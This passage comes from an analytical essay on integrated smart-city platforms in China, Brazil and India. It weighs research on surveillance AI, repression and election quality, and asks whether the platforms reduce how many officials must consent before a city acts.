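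None of these accounts compares its results with those from similar places without the system over the same period, and such a comparison could overturn their conclusions. If travel times fell by 15 per cent at the connected junctions and by 10 per cent at similar unconnected ones, the software would account for about 5 percentage points of the fall. A city could measure the effect fairly cheaply by switching the software on at randomly chosen junctions in alternate weeks and paying someone outside the project to time the traffic.

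Even a good result from that test would not show whether the benefit came from integration. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of China's 100 most congested cities, which estimated that data-driven signals cut peak-hour travel time by 11 per cent. But a traffic department can run smarter signals by itself, as cities with SCOOT and SCATS have done for decades. The case for joining services together needs a comparison with separate agencies that each have good modern software.

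### Who can read the logs

Builders also argue that integration makes officials easier to hold to account. When a duty officer rings the water company and asks it to delay a repair, the call may leave no record. A platform can record who made the same request, when, and what was on the screen. Wang and colleagues list auditable algorithmic decisions among the foundations of public trust in a city brain, and claim that automatic signal timing and subsidies make the system's "goodwill" verifiable.

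This would be an advantage over the telephone, provided that somebody independent can verify the log. If only the mayor's office can read it, the log makes the water company more answerable to the mayor without making the mayor more answerable to anyone. Even an accurate log could then help to concentrate power, because the mayor can see which engineer stalled an order and for how long, which makes stalling riskier.

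Wang and colleagues partly recognise the problem. They recommend writing transparency, explainability and auditability into statutory procedures, so that "black-box technologies" don't undermine accountability. The nine ministries instead rely on government guidance and industry self-discipline for oversight, and don't provide a way for courts, journalists or residents to inspect what a platform recorded.

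UN-Habitat's *Shanghai Manual* (2025) is more guarded about the technology than Wang and colleagues, whose report for the same agency carries a disclaimer that their views are not necessarily the UN's. In the introduction, UN-Habitat argues that a city's technology matters less than how people apply, govern and share it, and lists participation and transparency among the principles that should guide it. For logs, that would mean at least letting an auditor who doesn't work for the mayor read them without the mayor's permission.

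## The case that existing institutions decide where power goes

An auditor's ability to read a platform's logs without the mayor's permission depends on the city's laws and courts, and hardly at all on the software. More broadly, some political scientists and economists have found evidence that surveillance technology mostly strengthens whoever already rules. If that is also true of integrated platforms, a city's constitution would predict a platform's effects better than the technical design would. A platform would help an elected mayor run an accountable government faster, and it would help a party that controls the courts and the police stay in charge.

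### Who buys these systems

The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens studied why other countries wanted Chinese public-security platforms, which critics often describe as something China pushes on the rest of the world. In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020), she counted at least 80 countries that had adopted them since 2008. Her definition is fairly close to an integrated city platform, because it requires a system that combines data from many sources and supports at least one command centre, so a city that had only bought cameras didn't count. But these platforms serve the police, and few of them would run a water network.

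Mayors, provincial governors or heads of public safety often made the initial choice, wanting to cut crime or attract investment. Countries with high crime rates or strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt a platform. A country's level of democracy made little difference. France and Germany had such projects, as did Uganda, Pakistan, Laos and Saudi Arabia.

That spread shows that many kinds of government want the product, but not how it affects them. Greitens found almost no rigorous evidence on effects outside China. She also pointed out that a platform could make streets safer overall while helping police target the opposition.

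Greitens (2025) reported in later testimony to a US commission, *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration*, that the best predictor of which countries had received Chinese surveillance technology was a strategic partnership with China. She described two types of customer for Chinese security assistance: authoritarian governments that want to keep power, and governments that want to reduce violent crime. On the institutional view, the same platform would do different things for each type, but one government can easily want both to keep power and to reduce crime.

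Her cases from 2020 show institutions acting before a system is running. In the Philippines, legislators objected to a 12,000-camera Huawei project that would link the police, fire and prison agencies, and the interior secretary promised that Filipinos would handle all the data. In Malta, residents objected to facial recognition, while American officials worried about data reaching Beijing. The project's director replied that Huawei would not operate the equipment and that the data would stay in Malta. Both answers dealt with a foreign company's access but did not limit what the local police could do, which matters more for power within the city.

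### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Chinese police buy more facial recognition after protests, and it seems to help them curb unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, to local governments' contracts with facial-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government between a county and a province) rose by one standard deviation, public-security purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

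It is harder to find out whether the purchases reduced later unrest. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as though facial recognition causes protests. The economists got around this by using the weather. An algorithm picked out the conditions that best predicted local unrest, such as thunder on a day when people were protesting elsewhere in China. The economists then checked whether the same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in prefectures that already had more facial recognition. Their main estimate is roughly

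$$\text{unrest} = 0.92\,W - 0.23\,(W \times A) + \dots$$

where $W$ is how favourable the weather is to protest and $A$ is the stock of public-security AI, both in standard deviations from the average. In a prefecture with an average stock, one extra unit of protest weather goes with 0.92 units more unrest. With a stock one standard deviation higher, it goes with 0.69, a quarter less. Stocks of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together cut the effect by at least half, although cameras alone did not detectably reduce unrest.

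The 0.23 estimate has a standard error of 0.12, so the true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to about half. Beraja and colleagues also relied on news reports from a country that censors its press, though they got similar results for types of unrest that differ in political sensitivity.

AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and banks, had no significant effect on unrest. This gives the institutional view some support, since facial recognition did have an effect when the police bought it. But the evidence that the buyer matters is weaker than this contrast suggests, because the estimated reductions were 0.23 for public-security AI and 0.04 for the other bodies' AI, a gap of only about 1.5 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. The economists also counted contracts from "smart city" and digital urban management units as public-security contracts,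 so their results can't separate the effect of a police system from that of a city platform.

Institutions also affected the supply of technology. Companies that won a public-security contract after local unrest had released about 10 more software products two years later, an increase of 49 per cent, and became three times as likely to start exporting. The party's demand for control therefore helped determine what other governments could buy.

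### The same products in other countries

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) compiled data on 1,636 international surveillance AI deals from 2008 to 2021. They split the importing countries by Polity score, a standard rating of how democratic a country is. One group was mature democracies, with scores of 7 or more, and the other combined autocracies and weak democracies.

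Buying surveillance AI is a poor sign of dictatorship. Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies made an average of 14.7 smart-city deals each, and the other countries made 6.4. Autocracies and weak democracies buy more surveillance AI relative to their imports of other advanced technology, but they import less of that other technology. China, however, was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, compared with its exports of other advanced technology and after adjusting for the buyer's wealth and distance. American exports did not show this pattern.

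The timing of the deals suggests a political motive. In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest raised the chance of a deal with China that year by 7 to 10 percentage points, or by 4 to 6 points for smart-city deals alone. Mature democracies did not respond to unrest this way.

Beraja and colleagues then compared the quality of each country's elections at the start and end of the period. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, importing one standard deviation more from China in years of high unrest was associated with a fall of 0.56 on an index of election quality, which has a standard deviation of 0.7 across countries. The fall was similar but smaller when they counted only smart-city deals. They found no decline among 45 mature democracies.

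They do not claim that the imports caused the fall. A government that has decided to tighten its control may buy surveillance and rig elections as part of the same effort. Two other results fit that explanation: imports of Chinese weapons also rose with unrest, and surveillance imports from the United States were associated with a similar, though noisier, decline in elections. Rulers seem to have been buying whatever would help them from any available seller.

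The economists also report that only 1 of 21 heavier importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 lighter importers. This is suggestive at most, because a gap at least that large in the same direction would turn up about 11 per cent of the time if imports made no difference.

Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, come closer to estimating the causal effect of Huawei's technology. They used generalised synthetic controls, which compare each recipient country with an estimate of how it would have fared without the technology, based on countries that did not receive it. They found that the effect on digital repression depended on a country's existing political institutions. An earlier version with the same title, covering Africa, reports that the technology helped autocracies with surveillance, internet shutdowns and targeted repression.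 In African democracies it may have slightly reduced human rights abuses, but that estimate was less consistent. Huawei mainly sells telecommunications equipment, so these results provide little evidence about command centres in particular.

Surveillance tools can also cause harm in democracies. Brookings (2022), an American think tank, notes that they can lighten police work and sometimes remove bias, but that in practice they can also undermine people's rights and reinforce the biases they were meant to eliminate. Such harm could be serious for the people affected and still not show up in an index of election quality.

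### When surveillance replaces concessions

In the evidence so far, surveillance is a tool that rulers use when they need it. But if surveillance became cheap enough, it could change how much rulers must offer their people, and so change the institutions that use it.

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) explains how this could happen. A dictator faces a few radicals who might organise a protest and many moderates who might join it. People hide their opinions, so the police can't tell who is who. The dictator therefore buys off the moderates with benefits that everyone can use, such as hospitals and support for farming, which leaves the radicals without a following. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them is cheaper than providing those benefits.

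Suppose that enough welfare to keep the moderates from protesting costs a county 5 million yuan. Trying to arrest the organisers costs 1 million, and if the police fail to find them, a protest costs the county another 10 million. If the police find them with probability $p$, the expected cost of repression is $1 + 10(1-p)$ million yuan, which is cheaper than welfare when $p$ exceeds 0.6. Surveillance that raised $p$ from 0.4 to 0.8 would cut the expected cost of repression from 7 million to 3 million, and a county that cared only about money would switch from welfare to repression.

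Xu tested the theory on about 3,000 Chinese counties and districts, using the Golden Shield Project, a national programme of police surveillance. Its first phase linked population databases to identity scanners in places such as hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the petitioner's local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005 and about 280 had not. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences.

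Counties with a finished system went on to spend about 12 per cent more on public security than the comparison implied they otherwise would have. A model that adjusts for the previous year's spending instead gives about 4 per cent, and Xu treats these as upper and lower bounds. Welfare spending came out about 31 million yuan per county lower than expected and agricultural spending about 10 million lower, while education spending didn't clearly change. (Welfare spending still grew in these counties, but by less than elsewhere.)

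The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves that took effect between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners using a US congressional commission's database. Each pilot county detained about 0.1 more people a year than the comparison implied, a large difference given the average of 0.13. Pilot counties also had about 2 per cent fewer hospital beds than expected, but the numbers of welfare centres and school pupils showed no clear change.

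These results have weaknesses. Xu used police ministry awards for excellent work to infer which prefectures had finished the first phase, and police forces that win awards may have had fast-growing budgets anyway. The spending data stop in 2007, only two years after the first systems were complete, and they also include spending on courts and ordinary policing. The prisoner database has gaps. By 2017, the pilot counties no longer detained more people than the others. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide.

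If the estimates are roughly right, residents lost influence while the same party stayed in power. Their ability to cause trouble had given officials a reason to spend money on them, which amounted to a weak, informal veto. A gain in what Mann calls infrastructural power had weakened this practical limit on the rulers.

Rulers may also come to depend on fewer of their own staff. In the Chinese data, Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Xu suggests that digital surveillance could make dictators less reliant on soldiers and so less exposed to coups, but does not test this. A government can fall if its soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who prevents protests seldom has to order them to.

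It isn't clear how long such effects last. According to the abstract of a talk by Xu, posted by Rutgers (2022), digital surveillance suppresses political participation and can spread quickly because people barely notice it. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes people in China more compliant in everyday matters, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being monitored and reassess the risk of breaking the rules. If the deterrent weakens in this way, a government that has cut back on concessions may have to restore them.

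Defenders of the institutional view have a good reply to Xu's findings. Chinese counties could cut back on hospitals and arrest more people because no election or independent court would punish them for it, whereas a mayor in a mature democracy who tried this would probably face both. But on this account, technology still matters in places without those checks, where institutions allow surveillance to replace concessions and the technology determines how cheaply it can do so.

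The remaining disagreement is mostly about countries where courts and elections work badly but still constrain the government. A ruler there might use surveillance to weaken the opposition enough to take over the courts. This is difficult to see in Beraja and colleagues' trade data because they group weak democracies with autocracies, so a weak democracy that became a dictatorship would stay in the same group.

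### From surveillance to city platforms

Xu, like Beraja and colleagues, measured surveillance, mostly by the police, rather than integrated city platforms. That limits what their results can show about a system that also manages traffic and water.

These results could overstate the danger of a typical platform, because police buy facial recognition to watch people, while a city might buy a platform to shorten queues at junctions. The results could also understate the danger, because a platform that controls utilities might be able to cut off someone's water, which cameras cannot do. The Golden Shield's first phase is the closest of these systems to an integrated platform, as it combined records from many places, but all the records were for police use. The finding that facial recognition and cameras worked better together is weak evidence that joining systems adds to their power, because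 facial recognition needs pictures and a water meter would add much less.

The outcomes the studies measure are also a poor match, because protests, prisoners, welfare budgets and national elections reflect a government's power over its people. They don't show whether a mayor still needs the water company's agreement to close a valve. A city's agencies could lose every veto over the mayor without any change in the national election index. The studies are therefore decent evidence that the surveillance part of a platform helps rulers who face few checks, but very weak evidence about what happens inside city government.

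### Telling the two views apart

A better test would follow cities with different institutions, some of which install a platform and some of which don't. Let $\Delta C$ be the increase in concentrated power over ten years, measured by how many bodies lose a veto over important decisions. Let $T$ be 1 for a city that installs a platform and $W$ be 1 for a city whose government already faced weak checks, with both 0 otherwise. Researchers could then estimate

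$$\Delta C = \alpha + \beta T + \delta W + \gamma\,(T \times W)$$

If platforms reinforce existing power arrangements, $\beta$ should be near zero or negative and $\gamma$ should be positive. For example, if every city starts with six bodies that can block a major decision, cities with strong courts and councils might keep five with or without a platform, while cities with weak ones might keep four without a platform and two with one. If platforms change those arrangements, $\beta$ should be positive, and the number in cities with strong courts and councils might also fall, from five to three.

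This equation would miss changes in cities with middling institutions, because it treats each city's institutions as fixed from the start. If a platform helped a mayor overpower a struggling council, the city would count as one where checks were already weak, and the result would appear to support the institutional view. Researchers would need to track separately whether cities with middling institutions lose independent courts or competitive elections more often after installing a platform than similar cities without one. To attribute the decline to the platform, they would also need to show that it began after the platform started working, since an earlier decline would suggest that the government was already concentrating power.

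So far, the trade data loosely fit the first pattern. For mature democracies, the estimated change in election quality ranges from a fall of 0.16 to a rise of 0.29, depending on which factors the economists adjust for. The margin of error around the lowest estimate includes a fall as large as the one in autocracies and weak democracies.

Changes of government are another test. If a party that campaigned against the mayor's use of a platform wins an election and the agencies get their vetoes back, the institutions were probably in control. If winners with quite different aims repeatedly find reasons to keep the extra power, and this happens less in cities without a platform, that would be fairly good evidence that the technology has changed the mayor's office itself.

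## What the platforms can see and what they can operate

The critics' second premise was that joining a city's services lets someone direct them all from one place. Whether it does depends on what data a platform receives from each service, what it can operate, who owns the equipment and who could refuse. In the deployments with reasonably detailed accounts, platforms can monitor far more than they can operate, and traffic lights are the main exception. Most of these deployments are showcase projects, so a typical platform can probably do less.

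### Traffic

Hangzhou's City Brain operates traffic lights. *Platform urbanism and the Chinese smart city* (Caprotti and Liu, 2020) reports that by 2018 the system received data from 3,500 traffic cameras and covered 1,300 sets of lights, about a quarter of the crossroads in three districts. It also sent 200 traffic officers to incidents through alerts on their phones, without a dispatcher. These figures come from press reports, although Caprotti and Liu also visited the city twice that year and interviewed 11 technology executives, five officials and two taxi drivers.

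It isn't clear that anyone new gained control of the traffic lights. Lin and Wang report in *Urban management in authoritarian China* that the police lead the team that manages traffic through City Brain, which includes members from the transport and health departments. Seven transport officials helped design the software, and one of them told Caprotti and Liu that their leader wanted it to meet the department's demands. Both the police and the transport department could probably block a change to the signals that they disliked.

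Drivers have less say. City Brain reported more than 2,500 incidents a day, such as jaywalking and hit-and-runs, with a claimed accuracy of 95 per cent. If that means 5 per cent of the reports were wrong, the platform made about 125 mistakes a day. One of the taxi drivers complained that a camera could mistake a person walking around his car for a sign that he had been rude, and he would then lose three licence points and be fined 100 yuan. A wrongful fine matters more to most people than a badly timed green light, though this is only one driver's account.

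Indian cities also use their platforms to catch traffic offences. *AI for Urban Vigilance*, from the Indian government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, describes cameras that detect red-light violations, read number plates and send what they find to command centres. NITI Aayog's *How AI-powered Traffic Surveillance is Unlocking Safer, Smarter Indian Cities* says the authorities in Chandigarh flagged more than 300,000 violations in a year without hiring more staff. That is over 800 a day, so officers can't have spent long on each one. NITI Aayog is promoting these systems and doesn't say how many of the flags were mistaken.

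In Rio de Janeiro, a city traffic company, CET-Rio, manages the roads. *Estudo sobre a Introdução de Sistemas Inteligentes de Transporte*, an older study by Japan's development agency, JICA, describes a control centre with cameras, message signs and traffic lights that the city has connected to its wider operations centre. The operations centre can therefore control the lights, but it does so through CET-Rio, which runs them.

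### Electricity and other utilities

City Brain monitors electricity use in Hangzhou. Lin and Wang report that officials used this data to check which businesses had reopened after the pandemic closures. The platform also monitors the meters of more than 350 elderly people who live alone, and alerts social workers if consumption suddenly drops. These alerts could save a life, but meter readings can also reveal a lot about what happens inside a home.

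Lin and Wang describe no way for City Brain to switch the power on or off. Luque-Ayala and Marvin found that Rio's operations centre also monitored power, displaying cuts on its maps. The Zaozhuang and Delhi platforms, described below, have no reported ability to switch power either. This does not prove that no city platform can. Grid companies can already open and close switches from their own control rooms, and many smart meters let them disconnect a single customer. A platform would only need a link to those controls and permission to use them.

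In November 2026, China's Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development and eight other ministries issued an opinion listing the "lifelines" that cities should fit with sensors: gas, water, drainage, heating, bridges, tunnels and the underground corridors that carry several utilities. Electricity, which one would expect on this list, appears only in a later clause about using AI to improve everyday services. The omission might matter less than it seems, because the underground corridors often carry power cables.

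Neither the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, nor the National Energy Administration, which regulates energy, signed the opinion. The energy regulator comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, which did sign, so its missing signature is only weak evidence that it objected. But the opinion doesn't give cities control of the grid. Two companies owned by the central government run most of it, and a mayor who wanted to operate their switches would presumably need their agreement. City governments usually have much more influence over water and drainage.

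For pipes, Hefei's sensor network is likewise a monitoring system, with no reported control of the valves.

### Emergency response

Rio opened its operations centre in 2011 in response to the storms of April 2010, which killed more than 200 people in the state of Rio de Janeiro and left 15,000 families homeless. When Luque-Ayala and Marvin did their fieldwork in 2014, its screens showed video from over 800 cameras and the location of every municipal guard.

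The centre had little authority over the police because Brazil's constitution gives policing mainly to the states and the federal government. Those governments set up a separate control room for the police and the armed forces before the 2014 World Cup. The two rooms exchanged information and used similar technology, but different governments ran them.

Even the city's warning sirens involve a second agency. The head of the operations room explained during a visit that the centre triggers the sirens but Civil Defence staff sound them, according to minutes posted by the city's planning institute (Instituto Pereira Passos, 2023). The same staff check whether rainfall in an area has reached a set level.

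The city has since given the centre more authority. Prefeitura do Rio's *DECRETO RIO Nº 53566* (2023), signed by Mayor Eduardo Paes, requires 16 other municipal agencies to staff desks there around the clock. The operators remain employees of their own agencies, but in emergencies they must follow guidance from the centre's operations coordinator. The head of each agency remains responsible for what its teams do.

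This gives each operator two bosses. If the coordinator wants to close a tunnel and the head of the traffic company wants to keep it open, the decree doesn't specify who prevails, and it sets no penalty for an operator who sides with the company. But Paes left the centre to write the detailed procedures, which could easily favour the centre. The change applies to risks and emergencies, so it is closer to the temporary command that defenders of integration can best justify than to permanent control of the city.

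The G20 summit of November 2024 showed how the centre works with more powerful bodies. According to *Urban resilience in major events*, a case study based on direct observation and the centre's own records, the centre worked with more than 40 agencies and had over 4,000 cameras, with another 116 installed for the G20. It supplied video, maps and predictions, while a separate security committee decided matters of institutional security.

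The number of cameras had thus grown about fivefold in ten years, while major security decisions stayed outside the centre. Prefeitura do Rio has also described an expansion that would give the centre access to 10,000 new cameras, 4,000 of them with facial recognition, and to 3,000 connection points for traffic lights. A public-private partnership for street lighting was paying for the new building. The expansion would let the centre see more of the city and could also let it operate more equipment through the traffic-light connections.

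A smaller Chinese system has gone further with remote control. A high-tech industrial zone in Zaozhuang, a city in Shandong province, has its own city brain, which *Zaozhuang High-tech Industrial Development Zone, Shandong, China (People's Republic of)* describes for U4SSC, a United Nations smart-city initiative. The platform combines ground sensors, drones, satellite data and video to spot possible forest fires. People then verify each alert and decide what to send.

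Cameras and AI detect dangerously high water, set off nearby lights and sounds, and notify staff, who can operate the flood gates remotely. A person still decides whether to operate them but no longer has to be at the gate. A gatekeeper on the bank might notice someone standing downstream and refuse to open the gate, whereas a remote operator depends on what the camera shows. U4SSC lists lower staffing needs among the benefits, so the zone may also need fewer people whose refusal could matter.

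### Environment

Monitors on Zaozhuang's construction sites track noise and two sizes of fine dust. U4SSC reports that automated alarms activate "mitigation equipment", presumably water sprays, so the equipment seems to respond by itself. U4SSC also states that final decisions remain human-led, which doesn't quite fit unless it means that people chose the alarm levels beforehand. The stakes are low, since spraying a building site by mistake mostly wastes water.

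Delhi's platform is used mostly for monitoring. Pandey (2026), in *Delhi Launches AI-Powered Dust Portal 2.0 To Monitor Construction Pollution*, reported that in July 2026 the city launched a portal that receives camera footage and sensor readings from construction sites, and that nearly 800 sites had already joined. The Delhi Pollution Control Committee opened a command centre on 1 October. Hindustan Times' *Delhi govt opens command centre to track polluting activities* (2026) describes AI cameras that monitor more than 700 sites and satellite positioning that tracks road sweeping.

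The AI flags violations and suggests responses, but Hindustan Times' *Delhi's AI-driven pollution control room maps air, dust and pollution data* (2026) reports that cutting pollution still depends on inspections and enforcement on the ground. On 31 October, a month after the opening, the committee wrote to seven agencies asking them to deploy more officers on the ground and report their actions by 5pm each day, according to Hindustan Times' *DPCC asks seven agencies to submit daily pollution action reports by 5pm* (2026). The letter suggests that the committee cannot direct those agencies from its control room.

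Officials hold the power to punish builders. The Commission for Air Quality Management (CAQM) has authorised senior pollution-control officials to prosecute violators at sites of at least 500 square metres and municipal commissioners to do so at smaller ones. NDTV reported that an inspection drive starting in October 2025 had covered 1,262 sites and led to more than 200 notices, 48 closures and 35 penalties.

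Cameras could help inspectors choose where to go, but they produce more alerts for the same number of people to handle. CEEW, an Indian think tank, notes that checks in Delhi depend heavily on inspection squads, which can't practically cover more than 1,000 major sites. It recommends automated alerts partly because a record of repeat violations would help regulators build cases.

In November 2026 CAQM launched a second platform, a command centre called PAWAN, which covers Delhi and other areas across five states. It tracks pollution sources, violations and government agencies' responses, according to a report in the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). An agency that responds slowly will find this harder to hide, although the commission can't operate the agency's equipment remotely.

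### The services compared

| Service and deployment | What the platform receives | What it can operate | Who owns the equipment | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Hangzhou City Brain | Data from 3,500 cameras (2018) | Timing of traffic lights; also dispatches officers | City authorities | Police and transport officials |
| Traffic, Rio operations centre | Camera video and road conditions | Lights and signs, through the traffic company's control room | CET-Rio | CET-Rio, less clearly in an emergency |
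| Electricity, Hangzhou City Brain | Consumption of businesses and some households | No switching reported | Grid company | Grid company |
| Pipes, Hefei | Sensor readings | No valve control reported; issues warnings | Probably the utilities | Probably the utilities |
| Forest fires, Zaozhuang | Ground sensors, drones, satellites and video | Nothing reported; raises alerts | Unclear | Staff who verify the alerts |
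| Floods, Zaozhuang | Video of water levels | Local warnings automatically; gates when staff operate them | Unclear | Staff at the controls |
| Storms, Rio operations centre | Cameras, weather data and agency reports | Triggers sirens that Civil Defence staff sound | City agencies | Civil Defence |
| Construction dust, Zaozhuang | Noise, dust and video | Mitigation equipment, automatically | Unclear | Probably whoever sets the alarm levels |
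| Construction dust, Delhi | Cameras at over 700 sites | Nothing reported; flags violations | Builders run the sites | Inspectors and prosecutors |

Most actions that software takes alone, such as changing a traffic light or sounding a local warning, are minor and easy to reverse. On this evidence, the critics' second premise is roughly right for traffic within Hangzhou's connected districts and mostly wrong for the other services. However, an employee who can in principle refuse an order may not dare to if the person giving it also controls promotions.

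### Between plan and practice

Fieldwork in Chinese cities suggests that even monitoring is less automatic than it looks on the platforms' screens. *Weaving the Net* (Zhao and Douglas-Jones, 2022) studies data workers whom Shenzhen has recruited since 2013. They produce a fresh set of data every day for the city's "Smart Brain", as part of a system that divides the city into small grids and keeps track of its migrant population. Where a platform depends on such workers, its picture of the city is only as good as what they record. The workers may also learn things that a street camera can't capture, so relying on them doesn't necessarily make the system less intrusive.

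Hangzhou had to push its own departments to supply data. A city ordinance made sharing a legal duty, but officials evidently needed a more personal reason to comply. Lin and Wang, who interviewed ten local officials and three scholars between 2020 and 2022, report that officials' annual appraisals took into account how much data each of the city's 101 departments and localities uploaded. A department head who supplied too little could expect severe criticism from the mayor and worse chances of promotion.

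Most of the data the city used came from its own departments and affiliated institutions, even though Alibaba helped build the platform. Private data was less useful because companies used different specifications and calculation methods, so their data needed a lot of processing before the government could use it.

Officials also used the platform selectively, concentrating on policing and disease control because maintaining order counted heavily in their appraisals. School attendance, public utilities and welfare shared a single general team. This fits the institutional view quite well, since the platform could have served either purpose and the appraisal system made maintaining order more rewarding. But the sample is small, many interviewees were reluctant to discuss social control, and Lin and Wang don't claim that their findings apply to other cities.

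Having the technology also didn't ensure that it worked when needed. Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, had used smart-city systems for several years when torrential rain hit in July 2021. Lin and Wang report that its monitoring and flood-control systems performed poorly and many people were killed or injured. They blame divisions in the bureaucracy, which still hindered the flow of information between departments. Defenders of integration could cite this as a reason to integrate properly, while sceptics could reply that a shared platform had failed to overcome those divisions.

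Higher levels of government impose another limit. An official at Hangzhou's data bureau told Caprotti and Liu that the obstacle was often getting the state's permission rather than the technology. Hangzhou had wanted to launch a digital identity system, but the state gave the permit to Guangzhou. Buyers can restrict a platform too. When Kuala Lumpur adopted City Brain, the Malaysian authorities asked for a version that dealt only with traffic, urban planning and the environment.

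### Many brains instead of one

Some Chinese planners now doubt that a city should have a single brain. Wu Zhiqiang, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, sets out an alternative in his 2025 book *The AI City*. ScienceNet's *工程·新视界｜城市何以智能？* (2026), a notice for an online discussion with Wu, summarises his argument.

An AI that manages traffic might clear one jam by pushing the cars into another district. An AI that balances electricity demand might interfere with transport or public services. Even if each system does its own job well, the city as a whole may not run better. Wu argues that a bigger model wouldn't fix this, because it's a mistake to assume that a city's intelligence belongs in one model or platform. He proposes "many brains" instead. A follow-up paper by Wu and colleagues describes city intelligence as something that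 emerges from continuing interaction among residents, planners, AI agents, government bodies, infrastructure and the environment.

An invented example shows what difference this could make. Suppose that 40 electric buses need to charge before the evening rush, at 50 kilowatts each, but the extra 2 megawatts would overload the local grid. Delaying the charging would cost passengers a total of 3,000 minutes. A single platform could choose the plan with the lowest score on

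$$J = w_T D + w_E L$$

where $D$ is the delay in minutes, $L$ is the overload in megawatts, and $w_T$ and $w_E$ are the weights it gives them. Charging now scores $2w_E$ and waiting scores $3{,}000w_T$, so the platform charges the buses only if a megawatt of overload counts for less than 1,500 minutes of delay. Whoever set the weights has in effect made the decision, possibly months earlier.

With separate systems, the bus operator's AI and the grid company's AI would have to negotiate, and each owner could reject the result. This keeps more people involved and resembles a federated design. It could also be slow, and if the two sides can't agree, someone else has to decide. A city that permanently gave one office that job would be close to having a single central controller again. Separate systems would also do little to spread power if one administrator could change every agent's instructions.

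### What agents have changed

The clearest changes in 2025 and 2026 have been in dispatching staff and handling cases. *智慧城市迈向智能城市* (2026), a review by the consultancy Roland Berger, describes several systems running in Beijing. In a business district in Tongzhou, AI patrol cars look for problems on the street, and software assigns each one to the nearest cleaner or patrol worker within about a minute. Roland Berger reports that staff deal with over 95 per cent of these problems. In Haidian, AI patrols found 3.3 times as many incidents as manual patrols, and the cost of compiling the district's records fell by 60 per cent.

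The most consequential example is probably law enforcement in Beijing's economic development area, where the main case-handling agent consists of 11 specialised agents. They cut the time needed to assess a lead from three hours to five minutes, which in principle lets the same staff assess 36 times as many. Residents' complaints on related matters fell by nearly 40 per cent in a year. Better enforcement could explain the fall, but Roland Berger, the consultancy reporting it, offers no comparison with similar districts and has an interest in making this market look promising. A government that can pursue many more violations has gained a good deal of infrastructural power, even though the agents control no valves or gates.

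The evidence from Hangzhou is less clear. Roland Berger writes that City Brain 3.0 has moved from displaying data on screens to having AI do the work itself, and that peak congestion fell by almost 15 per cent after the city deployed large models. Caprotti and Liu note that Alibaba's early results for City Brain included a 9.2 per cent fall in peak-hour congestion. Roland Berger gives no baseline or method, so it is unclear whether the new figure is a further gain. The version number doesn't help much in dating the change, because Caprotti and Liu describe an earlier "City Brain 3.0" from June 2020.

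Other projects are at an earlier stage. Shanghai is piloting a new model of urban space on Fuxing Island, and Shenzhen has proposed a "self-evolving" city agent. *Towards Spatio-Temporal Intelligence Systems in Urban Space* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for an agent that uses a continually updated digital copy of the city to plan interventions, carries them out, and then updates the copy with the results. The paper shows how a shared prototype could serve several city services, which is still some way from a city handing over control of its equipment.

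American cities seem to have chosen more modest uses. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares 30 cases, in which city governments tended to use AI to streamline everyday operations and deal with residents, while the federal government used it more for surveillance and enforcement. Dedyaev chose the cases to identify patterns, so they can't show how common each use is.

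Roland Berger estimates that about 80 per cent of the resources and results in city AI are in traffic, public safety and enforcement, and municipal operations. It puts energy and infrastructure in a slower group because they are more technically demanding and require more departments to coordinate. It also recommends that people keep the final decision in high-risk uses while AI gradually takes over more of the frequent, low-risk ones. Somebody would have to decide which uses count as high-risk. Where staff can already open a flood gate remotely, a city could let an AI agent open it largely by changing the agent's permissions.

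## Whether fewer people have to agree before a city acts

An official can limit what a mayor does with a flood gate by refusing to open it, delaying for a week, or telling a newspaper about the order. Every government relies on people's cooperation to some degree, and a city that runs its services through separate agencies relies on many people. The critics' third premise was that whoever directs a platform can act with fewer people's consent. To test it, we first have to decide which people to count.

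### Two counts

Let $k$ be the fewest people who can carry out an action together, and let $b$ be the number of people who can each block it alone. The two are often equal, but they can differ. If any two of five keyholders can open a bank vault, then $k = 2$ and $b = 0$, because if one keyholder refuses, two of the others can still open it. A judge who can halt a demolition adds one to $b$ without changing $k$, because the crew can start work without the judge.

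Here is an invented example. A mayor wants to close a district's roads and cut its power during a protest. At first this takes 12 officials across four agencies, all of them indispensable, so $k = b = 12$. The city then installs a shared console with standing permissions, meaning that the agencies have approved this type of action in advance. Two named operators can now do the whole job, so $k = b = 2$. If each person refuses with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the chance that everyone complies is

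$$0.8^{12} \approx 7\% \text{ with 12 officials}, \qquad 0.8^{2} = 64\% \text{ with two operators.}$$

If they all decide alike, perhaps because they fear the same boss, the chance that everyone complies is 80 per cent, however many people are involved.

The officials' independence therefore matters as much as their number. Twelve officials who all think alike are a weaker check than two operators who make up their own minds. If the three officials in each agency follow their agency's head, only four people decide, and the chance of compliance is $0.8^4 \approx 41$ per cent. A mayor who filled those four posts with people who all took the same view could raise that chance to 80 per cent without buying any software.

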